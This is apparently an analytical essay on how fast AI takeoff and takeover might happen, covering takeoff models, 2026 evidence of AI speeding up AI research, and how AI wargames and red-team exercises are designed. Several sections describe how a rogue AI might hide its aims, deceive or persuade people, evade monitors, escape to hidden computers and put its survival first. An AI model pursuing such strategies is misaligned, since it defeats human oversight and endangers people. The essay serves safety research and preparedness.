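The formula leaves out a lot. *r* probably falls as software approaches its limits. A training run can take months no matter how clever the researchers are. The formula also leaves out new chips, which would speed up progress. Perhaps the biggest omission is that experiments need computing power, so doubling the number of AI researchers may not double the speed of research.

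A small change to the formula can reverse its result. Suppose that doubling software efficiency makes research only 2^0.6 times as fast, or about 1.5 times. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.6) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 18 percent longer than the last, whereas in the original formula it takes 11 percent less time. The 0.6 is invented, but forecasters who agree about *r* could easily disagree about this exponent, and therefore about whether there will be an explosion.

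### What the takeoff models estimate

Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate what happens once AI can do all AI research in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They give about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. To estimate how far software could improve, Davidson interviewed people about how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain. He calls these estimates especially speculative, and agrees with a critic that a wider range of estimates would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

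Besides AI that improves software, *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers AI that designs better chips and AI that automates the whole process of making them. Either could cause an intelligence explosion even if software improvements stalled. These explosions might start more gradually, but could still become very fast. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, whereas one that involves all of chip production would probably spread it across many countries and industries. A slower takeoff could therefore leave a rogue AI with more rivals.

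The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model around "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers' taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Faster coding helps less and less as the developer runs short of computing power for experiments, so progress depends increasingly on choosing the right experiments.

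In the model's median case, better taste alone doesn't cause an explosion, because each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20 percent longer than the last. But doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. In 17 percent, they speed up at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took roughly 30 percent less time than the one before. The new model also includes growth in computing power, so a takeoff can be fairly quick even when better taste alone wouldn't cause an explosion.

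With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 percent chance that AI will go from fully automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance that the transition will take under three years. Lifland raises these to 30 and 60 percent to account for possibilities the model leaves out, such as that AI might automate chip production and much of the economy, or that developers might switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

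Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* argues that enough copies of a human-level AI, working fast and sharing what they know, would together be superintelligent, even if no single copy ever surpassed a person. This route doesn't require AI to redesign itself. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on the paper, 1,000 copies could become 100 million in five years if their number grew tenfold each year. At that rate, the takeoff would take about as long. The paper also discusses obstacles that could slow it.

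### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

By late 2026, forecasters could compare these models with what was happening inside AI companies. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

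This estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it did this to avoid helping other developers.

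METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

A new technique can also speed up AI progress, even if people do all the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 on three of four measures. The likely cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

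Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since the work Claude leads still takes time and human supervision.

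Researchers also disagree about how to convert faster work into faster progress. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. He notes that others at METR disagree. But progress speeds up less than researchers' output does. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that people would have to work about five times as fast for AI to progress twice as fast. The AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. Anthropic has suggested a much higher figure, roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed.

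Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. But on 29 November its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps improve AI, for a recent jump in its models' abilities and faster releases. He added that Google wouldn't give up human oversight entirely, according to 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), a Chinese news report.

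Both accounts could be true. AI might be doing a lot of useful research while the remaining problems get harder, so that overall progress stays steady. Or it may be that the October analysis was done too early to show the gains Kavukcuoglu described. The head of an AI company also has reasons to make its progress sound impressive, so his remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this puts reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

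METR's estimate suggests that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but we can't infer from it whether the next doubling will take more or less time than the last. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, it will make as much progress in five years as it would have made in ten, which would be dramatic but far from an explosion. To distinguish a steady speed-up from a growing one, researchers need to measure it repeatedly, which they have only begun to do.

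### What could slow a takeover

A superintelligence would still have to gain control of the world after it came into existence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separates fast progress from immediate danger. METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, but agrees with Anthropic that the models posed low catastrophic risk.

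The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work and especially cautious where mistakes could be deadly. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, because a very capable system can't do much if people don't give it access to anything important.

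This is a good reason not to assume that superintelligence would bring immediate control. But AI companies seem much less cautious than hospitals or railways. If Anthropic's estimate is right, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in only six months. So an AI that wanted influence over its successors might not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

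Physical work is another obstacle. AI systems need chips, electricity and cooling, which depend on miners, builders and repair crews. An AI that got rid of these people too early would eventually break down. Suppose it needs a billion robots to replace them and starts with a million. The number of robots would have to double ten times, which takes ten years if it doubles every year and two and a half years if it doubles every three months.

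*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), considers what would happen if an attacker took over existing robots, including self-driving vehicles, drones, and household and industrial robots. If millions of these machines shared a weakness, a single software update could make them dangerous. The attacker might be a hostile state or a rogue AI.

Causing damage with stolen robots is much easier than running an economy with them. A fleet of hijacked delivery vans could block a city's roads, but it couldn't manufacture chips. Still, Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots have taken over repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore services after an attack.

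Killing everyone would be harder still. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors, some of them in places very hard to reach. Another RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), considers whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. The researchers couldn't rule it out, but thought it would be immensely challenging. Among other things, the AI would have to be able to keep itself running without human help.

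A takeover doesn't have to kill anyone, though, so this is an argument against quick extinction more than against quick takeover.

### Ways around the obstacles

An AI that needs people can try to keep them working for it. It might hide its aims and do a good job until people put it in charge, as in several published scenarios. It could also pay people, persuade them, or deceive them about what their work is for. With any of these methods, people could lose control long before the AI could survive without them.

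Human workers have leverage only if they know there is a problem and can act together. Suppose a government discovers that the AI running its power grid is disloyal. Engineers could shut down the data centres, but if the same AI manages hospitals and food deliveries, the shutdown might kill many people. Officials would probably argue about whether the evidence was good enough. Meanwhile, the AI would still depend on human workers, but that wouldn't do much to stop it if they kept working.

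These physical limits could therefore make a takeover last longer without giving people more warning. The extra time helps only if people use it to test the AI or build systems they can run without it.

### A single rogue AI and its rivals

Other AI systems might also stop a takeover. Under what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, loyal AI systems about as capable as the rogue one can copy any strategy it uses to gain power. The side that starts with more resources should then usually keep its advantage. One rogue copy on a few rented computers would have little chance against loyal systems with nearly all the world's data centres.

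The assumption could fail in three ways. A rogue AI may not care whether its methods harm people, so it can use threats that loyal systems won't copy. People may insist on approving everything their own AI does, which would slow the defence. Most importantly, the other systems may not be loyal. If they share the rogue AI's goals, or can make a deal with it, having more of them could make the takeover easier.

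Shutting down every advanced AI wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If a single copy had already escaped, people would have switched off the systems best able to find it. But leaving them all on means trusting them not to join in. The better choice depends on whether people can tell loyal systems from disloyal ones, and on how much a hidden copy could do with the little computing power it had.

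Takeoff speed affects how far ahead the leading system can get. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its closest rival. At today's pace, that may not give its AI a decisive advantage. If research goes ten times as fast, a three-month lead equals thirty months of progress at today's pace. If the leader's AI then goes rogue, the rival's loyal AI may be too weak to copy its strategy. This assumes that the rival doesn't shrink the gap by stealing the leader's work.

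A fast software takeoff would therefore make a quick takeover more plausible, even though it wouldn't produce robots. A slower takeoff that involved chip factories and many companies would give the AI more machines to use but also more competitors. It isn't obvious which would lead to the faster takeover.

### Whether these analyses are free of stories

People who build takeoff models have often read the same stories as everyone else, and some have written them. Kokotajlo is *AI 2027*'s lead author and also contributed to the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. In the post announcing the model, he says he intuitively expects "basically the same sequence of events described in AI 2027", perhaps a year or two later. He adjusts the model's takeoff results toward faster outcomes, using a distribution he says he "just eyeballed". Some of the model's inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive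 guesses.

We can't tell whether Kokotajlo's intuition produced the story or writing the story strengthened his intuition. But he did move toward a later date for automated coding because he trusted the model more than his own sense of where things were heading. The project's median date for that milestone became about three to five years later than in its previous model, mainly because of better modelling rather than new evidence. The mistake in the previous model involved diminishing returns to research, and it would have been much harder to find by writing a story.

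Models have format effects too, because research output is easier to put into an equation than a strike, a war or a sudden government ban on large training runs. Leaving out political resistance could make takeoff look too fast, while leaving out automated chip production could make it look too slow. A smooth curve may also hide a sudden breakthrough. Kokotajlo thinks arguments about how to model takeoff currently matter more than better estimates of the inputs.

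Arguments about takeover are closer to stories. Vermeer and colleagues illustrate the danger from robots with a hypothetical coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, though they say nobody needs science fiction to see that danger. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic also presents the future of AI research as a set of scenarios. In the third, AI fully improves itself and only computing power limits the pace.

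Writing fiction doesn't push everyone toward the same view. Ramez Naam (2026), who has published a science fiction trilogy, argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that one isn't imminent. He is only one writer, but any account of how storytelling affects experts has to allow for novelists who expect less dramatic change than many AI researchers do.

### Whether the analyses are faster than the scenarios

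Models without a plot mostly don't give faster takeoffs than stories do, though we would expect them to if plots made takeoffs too slow. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months. Lifland gives only a 30 percent chance that the similar step in the project's newer model will take less than a year. That model gives a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the median in the project's earlier forecast, so the project now expects slower takeoffs than it did when it wrote the story.

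The one-to-two-year takeoff in Loss of Control is close to Lifland's median of two years. Branwen's takeoff takes days or less, while the quickest outcomes that the AI Futures Project reports take months. *AI 2040* is slower than most of these estimates, but only because governments deliberately delay superintelligence. Cotra's naive extrapolation is faster than Lifland's median, but not clearly faster than *AI 2027*.

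This is evidence, but not very strong evidence, that published stories don't make *takeoff* too slow. The AI Futures Project made several of the estimates and wrote several of the stories, so it may have made the same mistakes in both. Davidson and Houlden worked separately from the project, but they measure how many years of progress happen in one year, which doesn't convert directly into the time between two milestones.

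There are no comparable figures for the *takeover* itself. The arguments suggest that an AI would probably need longer to replace human workers than to gain control over them, and that it might hide for most of that time. They don't establish whether gaining control would take an afternoon or five years. People who think the scenarios make takeovers too slow can point to ways an AI might move faster, and those who disagree can point to factories and rival AIs as sources of delay, but neither side has an independent estimate of how long a takeover would usually take.

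## How AI wargames and red-team exercises are built, and what happens in them

Players in an exercise can do things that nobody planned, but the designers decide when the crisis starts, how much time passes between decisions and what the AI can do. We can use an exercise to learn how long a takeover would take only if we can separate what the players caused from what the designers built in.

Three exercises have enough public documentation for us to try this.

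| | Robot Insurgency | AI Futures exercise | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 2 hours | 4 hours | 4 to 5 hours |
| Players | 10 to 16 | 8 to 14 | Usually 8 to 12 |
| Game time between decisions | 1 week | A few months | 2 years |
| Starting point | An attack, with technology much like today's | AI has just become a superhuman programmer | Roughly the present |
| Who controls the AI | The designers, in advance | A player | Nobody, but dice decide whether it is safe |

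### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this exercise four times in 2025, with fifty participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In the first turn, participants learn that someone has attacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that rogue AI agents are responsible and have started taking control of factories.

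Several of the designers' choices give people time to respond. The agents reveal themselves by killing people while the government can still meet and give orders. An AI that wanted to win would probably hide for longer, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*. A week then passes, and the agents still haven't won. Smith and colleagues also had participants assume that technology had hardly changed, which mostly rules out an AI with superhuman inventions. They set the crisis only 12 to 18 months in the future because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to explore what could go wrong soon.

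Even so, many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. If they were right, the warning window was zero, because people had known about the attack for a week but didn't learn that AI was behind it until the second turn, when it was too late to respond effectively.

Participants spent much of that week's meeting discussing who was responsible, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China had done it, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They looked for measures that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. In all four runs, participants asked whether the government could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale, and nobody knew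 which machines to start with.

The exercise ends with advice to the President, so it doesn't test whether the advice would have worked. "Nearly impossible" was the participants' opinion of a situation RAND had invented, so it isn't evidence about real takeovers. It does show that players may still feel they couldn't have won, even with a visible attack and a week's delay.

The team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times when RAND's Rich Girven described the wider series. Another exercise in the series, Viral Uplift, deals with biological threats (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). Girven says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction, which is the planning argument for choosing crises that people can still affect.

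In Two Moonshots, another exercise in the series, China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An American company then claims to have built it already. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Officials may therefore take dangerous shortcuts if they overestimate how fast events will move, or prepare too late if they underestimate it.

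RAND's European exercises provide more evidence about how slowly people respond than about how fast AI moves. The simulated crisis involved criminals misusing an AI model, not an AI takeover. Shamir and colleagues report that officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, and that international negotiations were too slow to help. In a takeover, people would need more warning to make up for delays like these.

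### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times, with players who include AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it doesn't feel able to predict later events with much confidence. It thinks major government intervention is unlikely before then, but expects governments to consider extreme measures afterwards. This starting point is also convenient for a game, because players in government roles immediately have important decisions to make.

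The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI in one of these games. About a dozen people took part, one of whom represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the pace of *AI 2027* however the players used them. Adler rolled dice to determine his AI's values, and the result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

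Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Novelists have the same problem. In an exercise, it makes the AI easier to beat, unless the facilitator compensates by ruling that its plans work better than they should. A reader of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's notes on building a larger exercise, suggested letting an online crowd play the AI, since many people together could come up with more ideas than one person could.

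One participant played two versions of the exercise with opposite results. In the first, the American government was much more competent and worried about AI than the participant expects in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI, and humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence, so it had little to offer an American government that didn't want to stop. Even Brazil was afraid to back China's proposal. The game started about nine months before superintelligence, which left China very little time to build a coalition, though Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

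People won the first game, but an American government determined to stop caused both its slower pace and the international cooperation, so we can't tell how much the extra time helped by itself. The two games are better evidence that the outcome depends on *which* government wants to stop than that a slower pace helps people win.

The same participant came away thinking that AI could effectively take over through persuasion quite early, before it was superhumanly persuasive. Everyone with power would need AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs could exploit any conflict between people. But the participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. A human playing a superintelligence may strategize worse than a real one would, but a generous facilitator can also give the AI powers that a real one wouldn't have.

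In another game, all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to improve themselves because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. Misaligned AIs have the same problem as people, since their successors might not share their goals. Readers of this story reasonably objected that an AI might expect a rival company's AI to go ahead even if it refuses, and that an AI only slightly smarter than people might find a way to make its successors loyal. Still, a takeoff could stall for this reason, and most takeoff models have no term for an AI that refuses to improve itself.

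A well-meaning AI in a different game also held back to give the world a smoother transition. The other players noticed it was hiding what it could do and were horrified, because they assumed it was plotting against them. People watching for early signs of a takeover may therefore raise the alarm about an AI that is trying to help.

In some games, people get a clear warning and still lose. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes one played in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and former officials. The AI went rogue openly, and the players persuaded the world to unplug its servers. But this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every other AI that might have been able to compete with it. Most of them agreed afterwards that the rogue AI would probably find a way to win.

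The players got about as good a warning as a writer could include to make a plot winnable, but they lost because their response took too long. They didn't play out the years in which the hidden AI was supposed to rebuild its power, so its victory was their prediction, much like the RAND participants' view that a response was nearly impossible. A group with more faith in human investigators might have declared a human victory from the same position.

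The AI Futures Project says that most runs end with superintelligence, sometimes aligned and sometimes not, and that a few include a world war. We couldn't work out how likely a takeover is from exact counts of these endings, because the counts depend on the dice that set the AI's values. Suppose misaligned AIs take over in 60 percent of their games and aligned ones never do. AI would then take over in 30 percent of all games if half of the AIs were misaligned, and in 50 percent if five in six were, even if everyone played the same way.

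### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises what three facilitators learned from 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team decides where to spend its research effort and can take two actions of its own invention. Teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's and can keep some secret. An American presidential election takes place every two turns, so each turn covers two years.

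The companies race toward what the game calls radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. The odds depend partly on earlier safety research, but after a bad roll, players can't do anything, and the facilitator narrates an unhappy ending. If that ending is a takeover, it takes no playing time and nobody gets to fight it. The players are still busy for hours, because all their important decisions come earlier. This shows that an exercise doesn't need a slow takeover to give people something to do.

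The designers also made AI progress *faster* than their own median forecasts. They wanted players to realise that progress might be quicker than they expected. They also wanted the world's politics to still look familiar at the end of the game, which was easier if less time had passed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the faster pace turned out to be surprisingly accurate. In this case, keeping the world familiar sped up the takeoff and seems to have made the game more realistic.

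In CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the game's makers say it helps people understand the "gradual development of AI". The development is gradual in the sense that players see AI pass through a series of levels, but it gets through them in a few turns.

Some of the facilitators' lessons are about why people run out of time. Companies tell governments that safety is important and then neglect it themselves. Governments usually react to the last problem instead of preparing for the next one. Global stability, which the game scores out of 10, typically falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. When one side is about to deploy the most advanced AI, the side that is behind often attacks.

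The games with the best outcomes were those where countries started cooperating early or paused before they reached the most advanced AI. But no team delayed deploying that AI because of safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about AI risk and had talked about it earlier in the game.

Players often resisted the idea that one company could become powerful enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the players may have had a realistic view of markets, or may have found such an extreme outcome hard to imagine, even though the East India Company once ruled much of India. If players arrive with this view, the fact that few games end with one company winning doesn't show that the format prevents it.

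The facilitators acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. They designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they admit to pushing its stories in particular directions. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied on memory for much of the rest. The three of them also shared lessons between games, so their observations aren't independent. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk. A pattern that recurred across games could therefore reflect how AI races really work, or the shared expectations of the players and facilitators.

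### How the format affects the pace

Turns are the most obvious difference between exercises and real crises, but they don't always make events easier to contest. Suppose players get six months of warning, starting at a random time. They could respond about 26 times if they made decisions weekly, or twice if they made them every three months. With two-year turns, they would have only a one-in-four chance of responding at all. A long turn can therefore keep players from acting on a warning that would be quite useful in reality, unless the facilitator pauses mid-turn to let them respond.

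The starting point matters more, because an exercise that starts late can make takeovers seem *harder* to stop than they are by leaving out the years when prevention would have been easiest. Robot Insurgency opens after the attack, so players can't prevent it, although RAND asks some groups to work backwards and consider what could have helped. The AI Futures exercise opens when a company already has a superhuman AI programmer. Intelligence Rising gives its players years to negotiate treaties and fund safety research.

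Simulating those years makes a session longer. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, Gruetzemacher says that he and his colleagues spent a lot of time trying to shorten Intelligence Rising and "it just doesn't work", but they do have a version that takes about three hours. RAND's two-hour session is easier to fit into an official's day, though it covers only a crisis and its immediate aftermath. A longer session isn't necessarily more informative, however. One person who had played both a 90-minute game and an AI Futures game of more than six hours thought they had learned about as much from each.

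A fixed session length may also discourage cooperation near the end. People often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, and the other side can punish them if they cheat. In the last turn there is no later punishment, so cheating is more attractive. If everyone expects cheating then, they have less reason to cooperate in the turn before it, and so on back to the beginning.

Experimental evidence supports this effect, though it comes from AI players. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four language models played 320 strategic games under different rules. In the standard version, 65 percent of the games ended in war. When the researchers told the models that the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war. Letting the models communicate reduced the share to 42.5 percent. People may be less ruthless than these models, but telling the models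 when the game would end was enough to make war more common.

Intelligence Rising fits this pattern. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or share the most advanced AI, and players usually broke the agreements they did reach. Hastily written deals often fell apart in the closing minutes. But players also had a reason to cheat within the story, since the first country to deploy such an AI might never have to fear punishment again. A real AI race could also have a final turn, in which case the game's format would exaggerate a real incentive to cheat.

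Designers also want every player to have a job. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* focuses on The Endgame, an exercise for about forty people. Its creator dropped the European Union because the people playing it had little to do. Three players represented the public, and after two rounds of complaining they tried to overthrow the US government. In early versions of Intelligence Rising, teams that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it also had little effect on the game.

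Cutting roles like these makes sense if the question is who wins a race. But gradual disempowerment is about people who have less and less to do, such as workers whom nobody needs to hire and voters whom politicians can ignore. An exercise that removes everyone without power can't show more people losing it. The remaining players are those who could stop a takeover, which may make the world seem more in control of its future than it is.

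In the notes, the designer was torn about whether players should be able to win. Letting events run without victory conditions seemed more scientific but less satisfying to play. The pressure to make a game satisfying would make takeovers too easy for players to defeat. But the same designer didn't think a game had to be fair to be interesting. The designer thought an even contest between humanity and AI would be boring and a poor model of reality, and wanted an AI that starts out weak and eventually becomes almost unstoppable.

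### Whether anyone has varied only the speed

To test how takeoff speed affects a takeover, we would want people to play the same game at different speeds. No published AI exercise seems to have done this. RAND's scenarios vary widely in pace, but they also differ in technology, attacker and politics. The two AI Futures games with opposite results differed in which government was competent. In Intelligence Rising, the teams' research choices help determine how fast AI advances.

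The method isn't new. *Wargaming AGI development* recommends wargames for exploring different takeoffs, and describes military games in which one group fights with current weapons and another with new ones. AI researchers have started doing something similar with AI players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 nuclear crisis games, and the researchers systematically varied the scenario to see how the models' behaviour changed.

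RAND's exercise would be easy to adapt to test how the delay between turns affects participants' responses. Every group could get the same first briefing, and the second turn could come a day, a week or six months later. If groups with more time asked for different measures, or were more hopeful, the delay would probably be the reason. RAND already plans to vary other things, such as whether participants can quickly identify the attacker.

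Such an experiment would need many games. If AI won 30 percent of slow games and 60 percent of fast ones, researchers would need about 42 games at each speed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a difference that large at the usual level of statistical significance. That is 84 games in total, nearly twice as many as the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in four years. AI players could play them much more cheaply, but they may not respond to time pressure as people do.

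A perfect experiment would show what people do when a takeoff lasts three months or three years, and perhaps whether they do better with more time. But it still couldn't show which speed to expect, because its designers would have to get the speeds from somewhere else.

### Red-team exercises

Red-team exercises need much less invention than wargames. The testers have a set period to look for weaknesses in a real target, such as a company's monitoring software, and report what they find. The defenders then fix the weaknesses, and ideally the testers check the fixes. Nobody has to slow an attack down to make it believable or to give a player in the role of a minister decisions to make.

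The time a red team takes isn't a good estimate of how long an AI would need. Suppose three testers have two weeks and find a serious weakness on the ninth day. Ten testers might have found it on the third day, and an AI running thousands of copies might need an hour. But the organisers may have given the testers documents and access that a real attacker would have to spend months getting. If the testers find nothing, the system might be secure, or they might have needed more time.

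Exploiting a weakness is also only one step in a takeover. An AI that got past a monitor would still have to find somewhere to run, gain resources and keep people from stopping it, and a test of the monitor can't show how long any of that would take. Adding up the times from separate tests wouldn't give the length of a takeover, because an AI could work on several steps at once or wait years between them.

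Red-team exercises assume a kind of contestability too, because the defenders can fix what the testers find before anyone uses it against them. Testing is meant to give defenders that chance, but a real attacker wouldn't. Organisers also have good reason to choose targets they can fix. A company can patch its monitoring software much more easily than it can make a whole country less dependent on AI, so red-team reports will contain more problems like flawed monitoring than like national dependence, regardless of which are more dangerous.

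These tests are more useful for measuring the defenders. Organisers can record when an attack begins, when someone notices it and when staff cut off the attacker's access. These records measure part of the warning and response times that tabletop players can only guess at. The figures may be too optimistic if staff know a test is under way. An unannounced test would avoid that problem, but it would still measure how quickly staff respond to human testers, who may be easier to notice than an AI that has learned what the monitors look for.

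## How biosecurity and cyber exercises handle fast or unwinnable events

Emergency planners rehearsed fast and hopeless crises long before anyone ran an AI wargame. People with smallpox feel well for a week or more after infection, so an attack can succeed before anyone knows about it, and intruders sometimes spend months inside a computer network before anyone notices. Planners have found several ways to give players something to practise when the attack has already succeeded, though their standard methods still favour crises that people can handle.

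### Objectives first, plot second

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out the standard American method in *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). Planners decide what to test before they choose a scenario. In one example, a city's staff have to send a public alert within 15 minutes of learning about a hazardous material spill. The planners can invent any spill that gives staff a reason to send the alert.

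In a full exercise, planners write a timeline of events and the actions they expect from players. At set times, controllers give players new information, called an inject, such as a call from a hospital. They also play the roles of anyone who isn't taking part. According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the scenario stays the same throughout the simplest tabletop exercises, while in more advanced ones each inject changes it.

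After an exercise, players discuss what went well and badly, and the organisers write an after-action report that assigns someone to fix each problem. The *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) from CISA, the US cyber defence agency, has evaluators trace each missed objective to its root cause.

None of this requires a slow crisis. HSEEP allows games with slow, deliberate decisions or rapid, stressful ones. An older edition, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2007), lets planners include a warning phase in a terrorism scenario if it suits their objectives.

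Other rules do make crises easier to manage. A FEMA training manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* (2021), requires objectives that players can achieve with the resources they have. The scenario should challenge local responders without overwhelming them. In HSEEP's *Situation Manual* (2020), a template for tabletop exercises, all players receive information at the same time. In a real emergency, a night-shift engineer might need hours to convince a manager, who then has to reach a minister. An exercise that skips those hours will make the response look too fast and a takeover look easier to stop.

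If players don't take an important action, a controller can also send a "contingency inject" to give them another chance. Suppose a team would notice 30 percent of attacks unaided and stop 80 percent of the attacks it knew about. It would stop 24 percent of attacks without hints, but 80 percent if controllers revealed every attack it missed. Evaluators can avoid overestimating the team by recording every hint as a failure to detect the attack.

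Designers expect some players to dispute the scenario. HSEEP's *Exercise Plan* (2020) warns players that "parts of the scenario may seem implausible" because the exercise has objectives to meet. It describes artificial features as normal in any exercise and necessary to finish in the time available. Players in a tabletop exercise can disagree about what to do, but must assume that events happen as presented. They can criticise the design afterwards on a feedback form.

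The rule against disputing the scenario is sensible for testing an alert system, since arguing about whether the spill could happen would use up the session. But it means players' cooperation isn't evidence that they find the scenario realistic. An expert who thinks an AI takeover would be over in an hour would have to set that view aside to take part in an exercise that lasts a simulated month.

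### Pandemics that players can't stop

Biosecurity exercises often end very badly. In Dark Winter, held in June 2001, former senior officials spent two days playing the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. The scenario opened with 24 people in Oklahoma City hospitals with what turned out to be smallpox. The players held three meetings, covering about two weeks of simulated time, and had only 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. According to Fox News' *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated*, the exercise ended with interstate commerce collapsing, crowds rioting and the council discussing martial law.

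By the last meeting, about 16,000 people had fallen ill and 1,000 had died. The more famous figures, three million infections and one million deaths, were projections for the following weeks. The players therefore didn't play through the worst of the disaster, much as the players in the AI Futures Project's Washington game didn't play through the hidden AI's eventual victory.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Clade X in a single day in May 2018. Ten players, many of them former officials, acted as government leaders facing an engineered virus. The story covered about 20 months and ended with 150 million people dead worldwide and still no vaccine. The organisers used this defeat to argue for work that has to start before a pandemic, such as developing the ability to make new vaccines in months instead of years.

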